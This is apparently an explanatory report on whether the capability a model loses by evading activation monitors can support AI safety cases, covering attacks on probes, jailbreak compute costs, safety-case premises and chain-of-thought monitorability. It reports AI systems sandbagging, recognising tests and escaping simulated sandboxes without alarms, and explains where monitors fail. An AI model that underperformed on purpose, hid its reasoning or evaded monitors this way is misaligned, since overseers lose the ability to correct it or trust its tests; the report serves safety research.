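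Evasion may reduce performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent on open-ended biology tasks, and nine attacks reduced its scores by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% on the question-and-answer benchmarks. However, the losses on the agent tasks ranged from under 2% to 76%, and the agents often stopped using the disguise partway through, so Zhu and colleagues do not treat 40% as the loss that a well-prepared attacker would face.

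### What could reconcile the results

The SQL test probably differs from the benchmarks most in how much the task needed the hidden information. In the SQL test, the monitors checked for SQL while the model was writing it, so the model had to hide information it was using for the task. A school mathematics problem doesn't require an unrelated concept, so by Zhao and Gordon's inequality, hiding that concept while solving the problem might not reduce performance at all.

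Harmful tasks probably fall in between. A model needs to know chemistry to explain how to make a poison, but it may not need to represent the request as harmful. A model that tells an elaborate lie has to keep track of what is true to stay consistent, and that tracking could be harder to hide. This is speculation, since none of these experiments compared concepts by how much a task depends on them.

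Difficulty matters too, because small errors add up over a long task. If evasion raised the chance of a mistake at each step from 1% to 3%, accuracy on a one-step task would fall only from 99% to 97%. On a task with 30 steps that all have to be right, it would fall from 74% to 40%. A standard benchmark of short questions could easily miss this. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on benchmarks that need more reasoning, at least for the stronger models, but they call the pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks. Nikolić and colleagues saw no such trend from school mathematics up to the hardest competition problems.

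Evasion also seems to reduce performance more when the monitors read more layers. In the first version of their paper, Bailey and colleagues reported a reliable negative correlation between SQL accuracy and the number of layers monitored, for all four kinds of monitor. This fits the two-probe example, because each extra monitored layer rules out some of the activations that the model could otherwise have used. It also implies that a small loss in performance when evading a probe on one layer is weak evidence about the loss from evading a monitor like Anthropic's, which reads every layer.

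Evading a monitor by changing a model's weights may reduce task performance less than doing so by changing only the input. Training can rearrange how the model does a task, so that later layers take the information from somewhere the monitor doesn't measure. An attacker who controls only the input can't change the model, and often has to add text that competes for the model's attention. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, attacks that added more text tended to reduce performance more. Nikolić and colleagues found that undoing refusals by fine-tuning reduced performance very little, but so did some attacks that changed only the input, so whether an attack changes the weights can't fully explain how much performance drops.

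It also matters whether the model was evading when it took the benchmark. If a model has learned to evade only in some circumstances and takes the benchmark in others, a normal score shows that the training did no lasting damage, but not that the model can evade without performing worse. The MMLU and GSM8K results from Lyons Keenan and colleagues don't have this problem.

### Lost capability and search effort

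Evasion can also require a long search, which researchers sometimes confuse with lost capability. The model may still perform perfectly once the evader finds something that works. The hardened Llama model, for example, took ten hours to defeat instead of ten minutes, but the experiment did not measure whether the model's answers had become less accurate.

Computer security researchers have long measured search effort as a "work factor", the amount of computation needed to break a system. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to attacks meant to overcome language models' refusals. They count every arithmetic operation an attack uses, including those of any helper model, and plot the share of successful attacks against the average computation spent. The curve shows how much computation an attack needs to succeed half the time.

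By this measure, the most compute-intensive attack they tried needed about 20 trillion operations against the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and about 400 trillion against the 7-billion-parameter version, a 20-fold increase. The least compute-intensive attack rose only from 8 trillion to 23 trillion, and it still succeeded against 94% of the requests within ten attempts. A defence that looks strong against a compute-intensive attack can therefore do little against one that needs less compute.

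Even the attack that needed the most compute took only 3 to 10 hours on one GPU for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. An attacker can also search for attacks on a small open-weight model and use them on another model. When this was tested, 15% of the attacks still worked.

Ehghaghi and colleagues score each attempt only as a success or a failure, so a harmful answer full of mistakes counts as much as a perfect one. They list this as a limitation. The jailbreak tax accounts for accuracy but leaves out attempts that the model refused. Comparing how dangerous two attacks are requires multiplying each one's success rate by its accuracy. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time with 30% accuracy yields 27 correct answers per 100 attempts, while one that succeeds 50% of the time with 80% accuracy yields 40.

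Search effort is usually a weaker obstacle to evasion than lost capability, because an evader can spread one search over many requests, while the capability loss recurs on every request. For example, a ten-hour search whose result works on 1,000 requests adds an average of 36 seconds to each.

A model that evades a monitor can sometimes make up for lost accuracy by trying more than once. Suppose evasion lowers its accuracy from 80% to 40%, but it can recognize a correct answer. Three independent attempts then produce at least one correct answer 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), which nearly restores the original performance, though each attempt also gives the monitor another chance to catch the model. Retrying works for code that the model can run and test, but much less well for laboratory instructions that only an expert could check. The same measured loss in accuracy may therefore protect against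 some harms far better than others.

### How to measure the cost properly

To measure soundly how much evasion reduces task performance, researchers have to compare the same model on the same task with and without evasion, using the best evader they can find, and each part of this is harder than it seems.

A task for measuring how much evasion lowers performance should require the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch, because otherwise the drop may be close to zero. It also needs answers that a program or an expert can check. The model should normally score well above chance but below perfect, because on a task that is too easy it can lose some ability without its score dropping.

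The comparison run has to come from a model that is willing to do the task. If the model partly refuses when it isn't evading, its normal score will be too low, and evasion will seem to reduce performance less than it does. Researchers also need a control for changes that have nothing to do with the monitor. Belrose and colleagues used random erasure for this. Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to sound harmful and compared them with versions reworded in an equally odd but innocent way. For a model fine-tuned to evade, the usual control is the same fine-tuning without the monitor.

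Accuracy in the evasion run should include only answers that the monitor missed at a fixed false-positive rate. The score without evasion should come from the same questions, because if evasion succeeds mainly on easy ones, accuracy among the successes will look high.

Small differences in accuracy also take large tests to detect. On 198 questions, a fall from 75% to 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points if the two runs are independent, and reducing the margin to 2 points would take nearly 4,000 questions. Comparing the two runs question by question takes fewer questions, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

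Finding the best evader matters most, because a clumsy one makes the performance loss look too large. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question under every attack and kept the best, and no single way was best more than about 20% of the time. Using one fixed way would have understated what the models could still do by several points on most attacks. Averaging over evaders also overstates the loss, since a real evader would choose the method that reduces performance least. To avoid rewarding luck, researchers should choose the best evader on one set of questions and measure its performance loss on another. They should report search effort in a separate column, so that readers can distinguish the effort of finding an evasion from the performance lost by using it.

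Even then, the result is only an upper limit on how much performance a model must lose to evade the monitor. If the best evader found loses 20%, someone may later find one that loses less.

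## Whether the cost of evasion can support a safety case

The measured loss is only an upper limit on how much capability a model must lose to evade the monitor. To rely on that loss, a developer needs a lower limit that holds for every evader, including untested ones. This gap matters most in a safety case, where the developer has to set out each step from the evidence to the conclusion.

### Claim, argument and evidence

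The claim in a safety case states what is safe, for what use and in what environment. The evidence is what the developer has measured or observed, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes its definition of a safety case from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, which ties safety to a given application in a given environment. For example, a model that is safe behind a company's interface may not be safe once anyone can download its weights.

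Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, ranks safety cases by how hard they are to make. The easiest is an inability case, where the developer argues that the system could not cause the harm in any plausible use. In a trustworthiness case, which is harder, the developer accepts that the system could cause the harm and offers evidence that it would not choose to. Schulz writes that AI companies have mostly relied on inability cases but may soon no longer be able to, citing the extra safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI added for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

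An argument from the cost of evasion is a conditional inability argument. The developer accepts that the model could cause the harm and could evade the monitor, but argues that it could not do both at once. If this were true, the monitor would not have to be impossible to evade, a standard that no activation monitor has met.

### The premises and what would refute them

The conclusion would be that the model cannot cause a particular harm without setting off the monitor. It needs four premises.

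| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The harm requires success at a hard task | An easier route to the same harm |
| Evading the monitor lowers performance below what the task needs | A model that completes the task, or a close substitute, without an alarm |
| The developer measured this against the strongest evader available | A better evader, or a real one with more time, skill or access than the tested one |
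| The result holds for the deployed model throughout the period covered | A model update, a new tool or a newly published evasion that restores the lost performance |

The second premise depends on how well the model still performs while evading the monitor, not on how much performance it loses. A model may still be capable enough to cause harm after losing half its ability, or may fall short after a very small loss if it was barely capable to begin with. The developer therefore has to know what level of performance the harm requires. Measurements so far range from no detectable loss on general benchmarks to a clear loss on SQL, and none of them used a dangerous task.

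Developers can make the third premise more plausible by giving the tested evader more access than a real one would have. An evader with full access to the model can do anything an ordinary user can. If a thorough search with full access finds only evasions that reduce the model's capability by at least 20%, a user limited to the interface should lose at least as much, though nobody can be sure that the search was thorough.

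The fourth premise can fail as soon as a model is updated. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. They point out that a new model behaves differently as soon as it goes live, but its monitor still uses rules based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them. Since ordinary fine-tuning can also make probes less accurate, a developer would have to repeat the measurement for every version.

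The argument also assumes that someone will act on an alarm in time. According to the same analysis, OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents comes about 30 minutes after the work. That delay hardly matters for a harm that takes weeks, but it is too long for one that a single command can cause.

### An invented example

Suppose a harmful task takes 50 steps, all of which have to succeed, and a model completes each step 98% of the time. Its chance of completing the whole task is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If evading the monitor lowers its success rate to 93% per step, that chance falls to 0.93⁵⁰, or about 2.7%, which is about 14 times lower.

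But the model may get more than one try. With 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.027)¹⁰⁰, or about 93%, so the loss of capability alone does not make the system safe. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per try would have to be below about 1 in 2,000. To show this directly with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 5,800 test runs without a single success.

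Other changes to the example also help the evader.

| Situation | Chance of completing the task while evading |
|---|---|
| 50 steps, one try | 2.7% |
| 50 steps, 100 independent tries | 93% |
| 50 steps, one try, and the model needs to evade in only 5 of them | 28% |
| 50 steps, one try, and the model can notice a failed step and repeat it once | 78% |
| One step, one try | 93% |

The last row describes single-step harms, such as leaking a password or deleting a backup. Errors cannot accumulate over one step, so the difference between 98% and 93% provides almost no protection.

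Now suppose that each try also has a 5% chance of setting off the monitor. Over 100 tries, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. This sounds reassuring, but the alarm may come after the harm. If the first alarm ends all further tries, the chance that an undetected success comes first is

s · (1 − d) / (1 − (1 − s) · (1 − d))

where s is the chance of success on each try and d is the chance of detection. With s at 2.7% and d at 5%, this is about 34%. If evasion cost the model nothing, so that s stayed at 36%, it would be 87%. The cost and the alarms therefore protect much better together than either does alone, though a one-in-three chance of a catastrophe is still unacceptable. Raising detection to 20% per try would reduce it to about 10%.

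These figures assume that the operator can tell the real alarms from the far more numerous false ones. They also assume that the tries are independent, but real tries usually are not. A model that fails because it lacks some fact will probably fail for the same reason next time. In the extreme case, it is no more likely to succeed in 100 tries than in one, which helps the developer. Correlated detection, however, helps the evader. A detection rate of 5% might mean that the monitor always catches one evasion in twenty and never catches the rest. A model that reused a single evasion would then have only a 5% chance of setting off an alarm in 100 tries, not 99%. If its successes were independent, it would have a nearly 90% chance of succeeding without an alarm. Choosing a different monitor at random for each try would reduce the correlation in detection, provided that the monitors did not share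 most of their misses.

### When people misuse a model

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could turn the effort of evasion into an estimate of risk. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk above a set threshold. A hypothetical developer would support this claim as follows:

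1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers try to get answers to them, and graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as an unprotected model would give. The result is a curve showing how much time it takes to get a given number of requests answered.
2. Experts estimate how likely a novice would be to succeed after a given time with an unprotected assistant, and how long novices would be willing to keep trying.
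3. The developer adds the time spent on evasion and recalculates the risk.

The third step uses the equation

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards, r is the number of harmful requests made so far, Q is the number a novice makes per day, and E(r) is the time it takes to get past the safeguards for all of them. The novice reaches the same chance of success as before, but later. The yearly risk is then

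R = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a success, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. To find how much risk the assistant adds, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without it.

For example, suppose 20 people a year attempt a harm that takes 120 requests, each makes two requests a day, and each person who finishes has a 10% chance of success. If half of them would keep going for the 60 days this takes, we would expect one success a year. If evasion adds 40 days and only a tenth would keep going for 100 days, we would expect 0.2 successes a year. This delay cuts the risk by 80% even though the assistant's answers are no worse.

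In this model, protection comes from search effort, not lost capability. The model counts lower-quality answers only as partly fulfilled requests, which works for missing details but less well for wrong ones. A novice who cannot recognize a mistake may follow it and ruin the whole attempt, however much time is available. Clymer and colleagues assume that time is the only way the assistant affects risk, so a developer who wanted credit for lost accuracy would have to lower the chance of success directly in the model.

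Credit for the capability lost to evasion would be most valuable when a universal jailbreak appears. Clymer and colleagues simulate this and assume that the assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who responds within one month has time to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. If evasion always reduced accuracy, the assistant would remain less dangerous than an unprotected one even after the jailbreak spread. But the most reliable attack Zhu and colleagues tested reduced performance by less than 5%, so it seems prudent to assume no loss, at least for text classifiers.

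Clymer and colleagues treat attempts as independent. They acknowledge that some of their model's assumptions are false, but believe a developer can make all of them conservative. Independence matters less here than in the invented 50-step example, because the expected damage depends only on the average chance of success. The greater danger is that someone shares an evasion online and raises that chance for everyone at once. The developer in their example therefore keeps red-teaming after release and buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them.

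The approach suits slow harms that require many requests. If a few answers are enough, a person may finish before the developer can respond, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. They also call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Still, developers can measure its central quantity, as Anthropic did when its red-teamers needed 30 hours to find a vulnerability. An activation monitor could be one of the safeguards in such a test, and the developer would not need to know how much capability a model loses by evading the monitor.

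### When the model itself may be the evader

Time is a much weaker barrier to a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) than to a human attacker, who may get bored or run out of money. A company may also run a great many copies of the model. The developer would therefore have to rely more on the capability the model loses by evading the monitor. This loss is harder to measure because the model may have a reason to do badly on the tests.

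To measure the capability loss from evasion, a developer has the model do a task normally and again while evading the monitor. The model can distort this measurement by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. If it sandbags only in the normal run, the loss looks too small and the developer is too cautious. If it sandbags only in the evading run, the loss looks too large. For instance, a model that can score 90% normally and 80% while evading might deliberately score 30% in the second run, so the developer would measure a loss of 60 points instead of 10. If it sandbags equally in both runs, the loss may look right while the developer underestimates what the model can do under either condition.

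Training the model to do its best in the evading run might reveal its real ability. But Schulz warns that a model could avoid trying the actions that training would reward, so that training never reinforces them. As of October 2025, when Schulz wrote, researchers had proposed ways to prevent this, but nobody had shown that they worked. A developer could also use a probe to look for sandbagging, but the safety case would then depend on another monitor that the same model might evade.

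There is some evidence that current models could sandbag selectively. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI found examples of strategic underperformance when it tested GPT-6 Astra, though it said the results do not mean that the model routinely deceives users. To underperform only on tests, a model also has to recognize them. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. A model that suspects a test may not cheat on it, but a developer can no longer assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use.

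Even the misuse case includes the premise that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. Clymer and colleagues gave two reasons to accept it. A misaligned model would be unlikely to have goals that involved helping novices cause mass harm, and models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The first reason still seems sound for misuse, but it doesn't apply to a model acting on its own goals. The second was a judgement about 2025 models, so a developer would have to reassess it for each new model.

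### A similar argument about visible reasoning

Safety researchers have already tried a similar argument with chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitors had failed on tasks the model could do without writing anything down, so the written reasoning could be a justification added afterwards, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026). On tasks the model can't do without writing, they argued, it has to use the text to work out its answer, so a monitor should be able to follow what it is doing.

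Schulz builds a two-part safety case on this idea. The developer first shows that the model cannot cause the harm without written reasoning, and then that a monitor would catch dangerous reasoning in the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

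Bürger and colleagues found a gap in the argument. They tested four open-weight models on hard tasks, including medical diagnosis, and counted the reasoning as necessary only when a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. To find out whether a fact about the patient mattered, they compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis with the fact present (p₁) and absent (p₀). At least

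(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers must then have depended on the fact. If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the share is at least 20%. On one difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required written reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence in their reasoning.

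A task can require written reasoning even when the part being monitored does not. For example, a model may have to write out each step of converting laboratory values, then take the patient's age into account without mentioning it. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning about the monitored property to become reliably visible only when processing that property itself takes many consecutive steps.

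The argument about activations has the same gap. The difficulty of the task is not enough to support it, because the harmful intent that a monitor looks for may have little to do with the hard part of the task.

Activations have one clear advantage over written reasoning, since a model can leave out written reasoning but cannot answer without computing activations. However, a developer can stop a model from writing out its reasoning and measure what it can still do, although Schulz notes that the model may do its working in the answer instead, or may sandbag. The developer cannot switch off detectable activations in a comparable way to see what ability remains, and so has to search for evasions instead.

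### How quickly the evidence can go out of date

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases and says OpenAI has so far relied partly on models' written chain of thought to achieve it. The study found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI expects that as models grow more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

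*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) warned in May that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade, and this is already happening. According to 凤凰网科技, in tests AISI reported in December, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working, whereas no model tested earlier got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes.

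*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by another group of researchers, reports a similar result. It estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time, without written reasoning, is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. A safety case built on that forecast would have been out of date within months.

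Difficulty still seems to help monitors, despite the December findings. AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. But the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

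Nobody has yet measured whether the capability loss from evading activation monitors is shrinking in the same way. The trend could be different, since Kowalski and colleagues found that newer versions in most model families had less control over their activations. But even if evasion kept multiplying failures by the same factor, it would protect less as models improved. Suppose a successor to the model in the 50-step example fails on 0.5% of steps instead of 2%, and evasion still makes failures 3.5 times as common. It would complete the task 41% of the time while evading, more often than the old model did without evading. A safety case should therefore state the performance that remains under evasion and should expire when the developer changes the model.

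### What a reviewer found in a real case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a long argument of this general kind about misaligned models. The first of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This claim is the closest counterpart to an argument from the cost of evasion, though Anthropic combines it with claims about the models' alignment and about measures that would limit the harm. Among other limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than it thinks.

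METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Based on material left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

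The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If the risk from current models is low mainly because their capability is limited, showing that evading monitors reduces it further adds little to a safety case. This evidence would matter more once a model could cause the harm when not evading monitors, but by then the developer could no longer rely on limited capability, the argument METR found most convincing. The developer would also have to show that the loss of capability was large for that model, which would probably be better at evading monitors and recognizing tests.

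METR's doubt about whether the methods would have revealed a higher risk also applies to any measurement of how much performance a model loses by evading a monitor. A developer could test its measurement methods by having one team train a model to evade the monitor with almost no loss in performance. A second team, unaware of this, would then measure the loss with its usual methods. If the second team reported a large loss, the developer would know that a large loss measured on the real model was not good evidence of safety.
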